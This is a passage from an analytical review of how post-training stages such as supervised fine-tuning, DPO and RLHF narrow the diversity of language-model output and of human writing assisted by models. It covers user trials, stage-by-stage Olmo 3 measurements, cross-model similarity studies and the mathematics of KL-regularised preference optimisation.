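The result is not direct evidence about preference tuning, because InstructGPT and GPT-3 differed in more than preference tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists davinci among its base GPT-3 models, and OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the page for davinci's replacement, confirms that such models have no training in following instructions. But text-davinci-003 came from a different base model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces it to code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of computer code. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) also traces it to code-davinci-002, citing OpenAI's index of models.

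| Model | Base model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci ("GPT-3" in the trial) | GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | None |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-003 ("InstructGPT" in the trial) | GPT-3.5 | Built on text-davinci-002, with reinforcement learning from human comparisons |

The trial compared the models in the top and bottom rows, so its result combines the effects of a newer base model, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Any of these could have reduced variety. A better base model may predict the next words of an essay more confidently and offer fewer alternatives. Training on instructions may teach a model to stick closely to the question, which would fit the repeated phrases about risky sports. Supervised fine-tuning also involved human preferences, because OpenAI's examples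 included model answers that raters had given top marks.

An additional arm with text-davinci-002 would have come much closer to isolating the effect of RLHF. Researchers can no longer add one because OpenAI withdrew all the text-davinci models, and the original davinci, on 4 January 2024. Both models in the trial are several generations old, and current assistants go through much longer post-training. The essays and suggestions are public, so researchers can still reanalyse them.

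### How firm the statistics are

The similarity scores are not independent, although the t-tests treat them as if they were. Each essay's score is its average similarity to the nine others on the same question in the same arm. One eccentric essay therefore lowers all nine of the other scores. To see how much this matters, write the similarity of essays $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

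where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how conventional essay $i$ is, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that pair. The average over all pairs is $\mu + 2\bar{a} + \bar{e}$. Chance variation in how conventional the ten essays are thus counts twice in the average, but the spread of the ten scores, from which the t-test estimates its error, reflects it less than once. With ten essays, the true standard error is between 1.5 and 2.25 times what the t-test assumes. The lower figure applies if all the variation is in $e$ and the higher one if it is all in $a$.

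The tests on single questions show signs of this problem. When key points are compared by wording, the GPT-3 essays differ significantly from the unaided ones on five of the ten questions, even though the two groups barely differ overall. GPT-3 may have raised similarity on some questions and lowered it on others, but errors as large as those above would by themselves produce about two to four false positives in ten tests. The InstructGPT essays also differ significantly from the unaided ones on five questions. (Padmakumar and He count six, but one of those has a p-value of 0.17.) The single-question tests therefore add little to the overall comparison.

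The test for the share of unique key points is sounder. Padmakumar and He pooled the essays from two arms, split them at random into two equal sets 1,000 times, and checked how often the gap between the random sets was as large as the real one. Shuffling whole essays avoids the problem with pairs. InstructGPT's lower share remained significant at every cut-off.

Even this test treats 100 essays as if 100 people had written them. The same 38 people wrote in every arm, which balances skill and taste between the arms, but two or three essays by one person provide less evidence than the same number by different people. The writers may also have carried habits from one essay to the next. Someone who had just used InstructGPT might then write a more conventional essay alone, which would make the measured effect too small. A better analysis would resample writers rather than essays, keeping each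 person's work together.

### Other trials with base models

No later trial appears to have given people a base model and its tuned version and then measured collective diversity. In their 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues varied the mix of models and how people worked with them, but they did not compare a base model with its tuned version.

An earlier trial, reported in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), came close to this comparison. It tested four models, including davinci and text-davinci-001, which share a base. In one task, 32 crowd workers had ten minutes to write sentences expressing a given metaphor, with suggestions from a randomly assigned model. The workers accepted 71% of davinci's suggestions and 51% of text-davinci-001's. Outside raters liked the sentences written with davinci most and those written with text-davinci-001 least.

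Lee and colleagues measured effort and quality, but not how similar different people's sentences were. They released their data, so someone could measure that similarity. Doing so would test the effect of supervised fine-tuning while keeping the base model the same, although data from 32 people and four metaphors could reveal only a large effect. The analysis would also have to account for the fact that people accepted more of davinci's suggestions.

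The trial shows that people can work with a base model. Davinci did well partly because the software put three example metaphors, each with a matching sentence, before every request, which showed the model what kind of text to produce.

### A trial that would separate the stages

A clean test would use one model family and randomly assign each person to write alone or with a copy of the model saved after a particular stage of training. The published Olmo 3 checkpoints would make this possible. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) already follows one model through its base version, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning, but without users. If $D$ is the collective diversity of what people write in each arm, then the total loss splits into steps:

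$$D_{\text{alone}} - D_{\text{final}} = (D_{\text{alone}} - D_{\text{base}}) + (D_{\text{base}} - D_{\text{SFT}}) + (D_{\text{SFT}} - D_{\text{DPO}}) + (D_{\text{DPO}} - D_{\text{final}})$$

The first bracket is the loss from using any language model, even an untuned one. The others are the additional losses from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and the last round. A negative bracket would mean that that stage restored some variety.

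The effect of each step still depends on the training before it. DPO might appear harmless only because supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of the variety. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes this point about a different outcome and addresses it by training models along five paths, with some stages omitted or reordered. A trial with users could similarly add an arm whose model skipped DPO.

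All arms would need the same interface. Inline suggestions suit a base model, but most people now use assistants by chatting, so a second version of the experiment could use chat and give every model, including the base one, a few example conversations to imitate. A keystroke log would again separate inserted text from what participants typed themselves. To measure anchoring as well, the experiment could let some participants in each arm see suggestions but not paste them.

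Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose post-training as a whole has an effect of 0.334 standard deviations, the size de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis gives for using AI at all. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 140 people per arm under the usual formula, which assumes independent scores. If the three training stages contributed equally, each stage's effect would be a third as large, and detecting it would take nine times as many people, about 1,270 per arm or more than 6,000 across the five arms.

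## Measurements of models before and after each training stage

Researchers can test directly whether training affects diversity by giving the same prompt to a base model and every later version of it, then measuring how varied each version's answers are. Sampling a model costs much less than running a trial with thousands of people.

### Early findings

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) was one of the early systematic tests. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), RLHF made summaries more alike, both for repeated summaries of one text and across different texts. RLHF made no meaningful difference to variety when the task was following general instructions.

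*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, introduced the term "generative monoculture" for model output that covers a narrower range than the human writing the model learned from. For example, the average tone varies more from book to book in reviews on the book site Goodreads than in reviews written by a model. The comparison is between the finished output and the training data, so it can't show which stage of training caused the narrowing.

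Later studies compared training stages but attributed the loss of diversity to different ones: DPO for stories, the reward step for other creative tasks, and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews the possible causes of this loss and concludes that researchers have most consistently identified post-training as the main one.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had 500 prompts. Each version answered every prompt 16 times under the same sampling settings, and the main measure was the average distance in meaning between the 16 answers.

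Besides the Think and Instruct lines, they tested six "RL-Zero" models, which the developer trained from the base model using only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
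| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The −38 in the Instruct row is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. The second round, on a wider set of examples, raised this to 62%.

Another reason DPO had a small effect in the Think line is that fine-tuning had left less diversity to remove there than in the Instruct line. DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining diversity in the Think line and more than a third in the Instruct line, and both lines ended with nearly the same level of diversity.

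The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the mean distances in meaning for three of them:

| Version | Stories | Contested questions | One-sentence news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 0.408 | 0.451 |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.240 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 0.276 | 0.141 | 0.282 |
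| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.081 |

For stories, most of the loss of diversity had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning in both lines, and DPO removed only another 6 to 9% of the base model's diversity. For the news summaries in the Instruct line, DPO alone removed 44%.

Sixteen stories from the Olmo 3 base model had a Vendi score of 6.9, meaning they were as varied as 6.9 completely unrelated stories. The finished Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6, but a language model rated their stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety, but their stories were rated better only about half the time. No version of Olmo 3 in the study wrote stories that were both much better than the base model's and as varied.

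This trade-off may be less stark than it looks, for two reasons. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a fully trained assistant, which may favour the kind of story that other assistants write. And some of the base model's variety is probably just bad writing, since a story that drifts off topic is very different from the others but has little value. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) excluded this same base model because it did not produce coherent stories and kept exceeding the word limit.

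The RL-Zero result shows that post-training does not have to narrow a model much. The amount of narrowing seems to depend on the reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the models rewarded for working code kept 88%. But these models were also much less useful, solving 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

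### Meaning, wording and mistakes

Across all 15 tasks, the average distance in meaning fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, while the index of varied wording stayed level or rose. Base models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, so part of the rise may come from less repetition rather than a wider vocabulary.

For a third measure, Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the sentences of one answer implied or contradicted those of another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. The stories scored 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, not far below the 1.15 for RL-Zero, which suggests that the finished models' stories still differ in what happens in them. However, the classifier compares sentences in matching positions, so it could count a contradiction if the heroine is a baker in one story and a librarian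 in another, even if the plot is the same.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice, once among all 16 answers ($D$) and once among the correct ones only ($D^{c}$). The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

$$\frac{D^{c}_{\text{base}} - D^{c}_{\text{tuned}}}{D_{\text{base}} - D_{\text{tuned}}}$$

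and the rest comes from no longer giving wrong answers. The real share was 83% for instructions with strict format rules, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. So "alignment destroys diversity" and "alignment only removes errors" are each roughly right for some task. Unfortunately, there is no answer key for a story or a product idea, so this method can't divide up the loss in the tasks that matter most for collective diversity.

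The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which might itself have made its answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the model skip the reasoning. They report that variety did not come back on any task, but their figures are less uniform. The distance between stories rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, so the narrowing in stories comes mostly from the model itself. The distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. However, the quality of news summaries dropped sharply without the reasoning, so the recovered variety may largely reflect poor summaries.

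### What fine-tuning examples pass on

Karouzos and colleagues link the stage at which diversity disappears to the training data. The Think model, whose two teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, lost most of its variety straight away, while the Instruct model, with its broader data, lost more of it later. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two training histories from one model family, and they did not vary the data while holding everything else fixed.

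It also doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had already been through post-training, and so had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which supplied examples for Instruct. If preference tuning had made GPT-4 repetitive, a model that imitates GPT-4's answers would be repetitive too, and the loss of diversity would appear in the table under supervised fine-tuning. Separating the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference tuning would require a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned on answers that many different people wrote.

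Skobelev and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt coincide, in the model and in a human population, and divided one by the other:

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{human}}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied than people. Four small models that already followed instructions answered questions from three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough real respondents' answers, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, where the measure was how similar the programs' structures were, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 at the start, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1.

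They also proved that this has to happen if the model learns well enough. Let $p$ be the distribution of human answers and $q$ the model's. Then

$$|C_p - C_q| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where the KL divergence is the extra error the model makes in predicting human answers, beyond what is unavoidable. As that error goes to zero, the gap in variety must go to zero as well. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. It reproduces the variety of its examples. Survey answers and short programs are a long way from fiction, though, and a developer who wants a good assistant usually doesn't want the full range of human answers.

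In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used one-sided examples to train models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, in everyday decisions that people could reasonably make either way. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, DPO on one and RLHF on another. With every method, the favoured side dominated the model's ordinary answers after training, even on topics left out of the training. The models given supervised fine-tuning chose that side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data.

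The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which of two answers matched the view they were supposed to adopt, not because they refused. If this carries over to ordinary assistants, users who ask for something different may still get much the same thing. But Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, so their experiments show what effects each method can have, not how large those effects are in a commercial model.

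*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) is a more concrete attempt to trace a habit to its source, in this case models' habit of writing stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno asked four small models for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI (the developer of Olmo). Of the 20,000 stories, 51% had a lighthouse, 26.5% had an Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of recent English novels.

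Since Olmo's training data are public, Hamilton and Mimno could search them. The 11 words were rare in the pre-training data. They were also fairly rare in post-training, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories (under 4%) had one. They were more concentrated in the later stages:

| Stage of Olmo 3's post-training | Stories in the data | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
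| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno take this as a sign that a small dataset can have a large effect when a powerful alignment method uses it. They may be right, but the two figures, under 4% and 88%, aren't directly comparable. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, and a request for a story about a video-game hero leaves no room for Elias. The relevant share is among stories written without a given subject, and it could be much higher. They also counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, a preference for such stories can't explain their spread.

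### Stories by models and by people

None of this shows that people would give more varied responses to the same prompt. For *Echoes in AI* (2025), Xu, Jojic and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka and collected 100 endings. In the story, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up. None of GPT-4's endings resembled Kafka's. In 50 the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

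To measure this more generally, they took 100 stories and television plots by people, along with others that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts, and cut them all into short segments. For each segment, they had a model continue the story 20 times from each earlier point and checked how often the segment's plot element appeared. Plot elements from the models' stories appeared often in the continuations, while those from the human stories rarely did.

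Xu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compared human stories with continuations by models but never with continuations by other people. It shows that models seldom predict what a person will write. The result would be the same even if a hundred people all wrote the same continuation, in which the policeman says "Give it up!".

D K and Hatzel collected stories of 200 to 300 words from a Reddit forum where users write to a shared prompt. They chose pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither author was likely to have copied the other. Ten models wrote stories for the same 44 prompts. The test was to decide which of two stories was closer in narrative to a third. Two people agreed on 86% of a sample of 100 choices. An automatic method that compares the stories' themes, actions and outcomes agreed with people on 82%, and D K and Hatzel used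 it for 53,240 choices.

For most of the larger models, another story by the same model was closer to the starting story in 80 to 90% of the comparisons that included one. When a human wrote the starting story, another human story was closer in only 30.8% of such comparisons. When a model wrote the starting story, a human story was closer 9.2 to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model.

The 30.8% means that human stories are usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This happens when models write near the middle of the range of human stories. Similarly, in a town built around a central square, most residents live closer to the square than to a randomly chosen resident. Consistent with this, when the comparison was limited to four leading models and clear-cut judgements, the second human story was judged closer only 6.8% of the time. Against the small Olmo models, whose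 stories were altogether unlike people's, it was judged closer half the time.

The comparison includes Olmo's Instruct line after each stage of post-training. The version with only supervised fine-tuning had the least self-similar stories of all ten models (62.6%), and the stories became more self-similar after DPO and reinforcement learning. This agrees with the distances Karouzos and colleagues found for stories, which DPO reduced further, but by less than earlier training had. Because the set has no usable base model, the comparison can't show how much diversity was lost before DPO.

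### Using several companies' assistants

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give similar answers, which suggests that using different companies' assistants would preserve less of a population's variety than one might hope. They gave 100 open-ended requests, based on what real users had asked a chatbot, to 25 models and took 50 answers from each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from one company wrote the same motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI shared whole phrases in a product description for phone cases.

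Jiang and colleagues note that two answers chosen at random from the whole pool have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is a very low baseline, since such answers usually respond to different requests. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-request pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but the models' answers are still more alike than that alone would explain.

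The critique also corrects the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors about time and saw two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the metaphors and found a river in 90.2% of the answers from the 43 models, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%. The answers were therefore more concentrated than Jiang and colleagues described, though with a long tail of rare alternatives. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models might use the metaphor about as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison, but gave up on the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

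These figures allow a rough estimate of what several assistants would achieve. If $k$ assistants are equally popular, two random users have the same one with probability $1/k$, so the expected similarity of the answers they see is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{k}\,S_{\text{same}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big) S_{\text{different}}$$

Responses from two different assistants have a similarity of about 0.77, the middle of Jiang and colleagues' range. If two responses from the same assistant are assumed to score 0.85, drawing equally from four assistants lowers the average similarity from 0.85 to 0.79, and adding more assistants cannot lower it below 0.77. Different ideas already score about 0.71, so four assistants would remove a little over 40% of the excess above that level, and an unlimited number would remove less than 60%.

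The benefit seems to be smaller for plots. When Xu and colleagues compared Llama 3's stories with continuations by GPT-4 instead of Llama 3's own, the uniqueness score rose by 0.6 points for television plots and 1.6 for forum stories. The gap between Llama 3 and people was more than 6 points.

One company's preference tuning does not easily explain why models from different companies produce similar output. Shared sources of text, similar tastes among raters, and training on each other's output could all cause this similarity. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, and they did not compare the models they tested with the base versions.

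### Variety among good answers

The strongest evidence that alignment doesn't simply reduce diversity comes from counting only answers that are good enough to use. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) found that preference-tuned models had more diversity among high-quality outputs, even though post-training usually lowers diversity overall.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. A base model produces 100 product ideas, of which 10 are usable, all different. The tuned model also produces 100, of which 90 are usable but fall into 20 equally common types. The tuned model has supplied twice as many distinct usable ideas, so it is clearly the better source for one person who reads all 100. But if many people each take one usable idea, any two using the tuned model will pick the same type 5% of the time, while two using the base model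 almost never will. Collective diversity depends on how often people's ideas coincide, so a model can supply more good ideas and still reduce it. The gain in good ideas also doesn't appear everywhere. On Olmo's school mathematics problems, the base model's correct solutions were still slightly more varied than those of the finished models, with a Vendi score of 1.7 against 1.3 to 1.6.

Some recent assistants match people's variety, at least on long tasks. In an earlier project, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task 20 times each to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents worked alone from research design to written conclusion and kept no memory of earlier runs.

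| | 20 human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models per team or run | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Median similarity of two models' methods (0 to 1) | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Largest set of identical models | 3 | 18 | 17 |

The similarity score is the share of all the methodological choices in two statistical models that appear in both. By this measure, Claude Code's models were as varied as the human teams'. Alizadeh and colleagues say that Codex matched human diversity too, but that claim fits the number of models Codex ran much better than it fits their methods, which were clearly less varied than the human teams'. Even so, neither agent settled on one standard analysis, and their estimates were mostly close to the human teams'.

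An analysis like this involves well over a hundred small decisions, and two runs can diverge at each one, whereas a request for a metaphor gives them only one chance to diverge. The agents also narrowed some choices while widening others. Half of Claude Code's runs used the 13 countries of an earlier well-known study, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and both agents rarely included Eastern Europe. If many researchers used such agents for their analyses, published studies could use more statistical methods than before but cover fewer countries.

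## Why training on preferences narrows a model's output

In both lines of Olmo 3, preference tuning removed some of the variety left after supervised fine-tuning. The objective that developers usually train towards is itself narrow. At the usual settings, even unlimited data and perfect training would produce a model whose answers vary less than the tastes of the people who judged them. Flaws in the training, such as too little data or a poor scoring model, could also cause a loss of variety.

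### The objective and its optimum

The scoring model in RLHF gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$. The developer fits these rewards so that the gap between two of them predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0 between two responses' reward scores corresponds to an even split among raters, a gap of 0.41 to a split of 60 to 40, and a gap of 1.39 to a split of 80 to 20.

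Training then changes the model's probabilities, $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model gives. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The KL divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, is zero if the tuned model gives every answer exactly as often as the starting model did, and it grows as those frequencies diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without the penalty, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

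With the penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training cannot change the first part, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So maximising a penalised reward amounts to copying a particular target distribution.

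DPO has no scoring model, but it aims at the same target. Rearranging the optimum gives the reward in terms of the tuned model's own probabilities:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels $Z$, because only the difference between two rewards matters. The formula then predicts the raters' choices using only the two models' probabilities, and DPO adjusts the tuned model until the predictions fit the choices. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) sets out this derivation and credits it to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO. Anything that narrows the target therefore affects both methods.

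### From a mild majority to near-uniform output

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. In the optimum, the odds of the first answer against the second are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \Big(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model gives the first answer 60% of the time, in proportion to people's tastes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives that answer 98.3% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

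| Raters who prefer the first answer | Its share of output, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Collective diversity depends on how often two users get different answers. In the 60% case, their answers differ 48% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 3.4% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$.

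The cause is that an answer's reward doesn't depend on how often the model gives it. A rater sees one pair at a time, so the thousandth copy of a popular answer earns as much as the first, and the KL penalty is the only thing holding the model back. At $\beta = 0.1$ it holds back very little. Moving from an even split to 98.3% raises the average reward by 0.196, while the KL divergence rises to 0.607, which at a price of 0.1 costs only 0.061. At a price of 1 the same move would cost three times what it gains. (The value $\beta = 1$ is special only because Bradley–Terry rewards are measured in log odds. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.)

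Tuning can make one answer dominate even when only a minority of people like it best. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to many answers. Under a standard model of how people rank answers, tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by the share of people who like it best, raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose the starting model uses ten plots equally often, 15% of readers like one plot best, and the other nine plots split the remaining readers equally. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first plot makes up 92% of the tuned model's stories, although 85% of readers prefer a different one.

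Amplifying majorities can help when raters make mistakes. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that is probably random error. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and the rest choose wrongly, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is an improvement. But a 60–40 split looks the same in the data whether it comes from mistakes, from two camps with different tastes, or from people who hardly care. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. Raters split almost evenly between them because nobody minds which one a writer uses, yet a model that optimizes the training objective may still almost never use one of them.

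### Familiar text as a tie-breaker

Output can also narrow when raters don't disagree about quality at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this bias gets into the reward. They use the starting model's log probability as a measure of familiarity and write

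$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The starting model's probability now counts twice, once because the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to it and again because raters like what is probable. Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all and only the power is left. Here is the effect on three such answers when $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so that the exponent is 3:

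| Answer | Starting probability | Cubed | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 | 78% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 17% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 5% |

Two users would have received the same answer 38% of the time before tuning, and 64% of the time after it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 using one large base model and 0.65 using another (each ± 0.07). An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42 to 47%. In four more datasets, scored with five smaller base models, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The lowest of those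 rates could be due to chance, and the pairs in these datasets were not matched for correctness, so some of the more probable answers may have been preferred because they were better.

Matching HelpSteer answers on correctness doesn't rule out differences in quality either. A fluent, conventionally organised answer may be more helpful than an equally correct one that is hard to follow, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect quality rather than bias.

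The size of the effect is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, but their formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If all answers are $T$ tokens long, the converted exponent is $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 2.1 for a five-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token one. At $\beta = 0.01$, the figures are 12.4 and 1.3. By this rough calculation, the measured bias would strongly narrow the answers to a request for a title or a name, but would narrow short stories much less than an exponent of 3 suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that the bias plays a central role in the loss of variety, but their estimate doesn't show that for long texts.

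The two mechanisms also favour different answers. Typicality bias can only make the starting model's likely answers even likelier, while majority amplification can make a rare answer common if enough raters like it slightly better. Elias the lighthouse keeper may be an example of majority amplification, since he was rare in Olmo's pre-training data. But typicality bias could explain him instead if the starting model already tended to produce him when asked for a story with no given subject.

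Skobelev and colleagues note that mechanisms like these two persist as the amount of preference data grows, because they come from the population of raters rather than from sampling error.

### A narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, put both effects in one equation. ("Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model's concentration on one or a few answers.) For any two answers, the optimum satisfies

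$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers start out equally likely, a small difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability. With a gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the better answer ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two answers get equal rewards, they keep their starting ratio whatever $\beta$ is. This is typical of training on mathematics, where every correct solution gets a reward of 1, so a correct but unusual method stays as rare, relative to the usual one, as it was at the start.

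When a rare answer is better than a common one, training preserves variety only within a narrow range of $\beta$. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and an answer about one seventh as likely has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely in the optimum only when $\beta$ is about 0.13. Above that value the common answer is more likely, and well below it the better answer has almost all the probability.

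*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is of little use to a population of writers, because that probability can be tiny. In the case where 80% of raters prefer one answer, the other has a probability of about one in a million.

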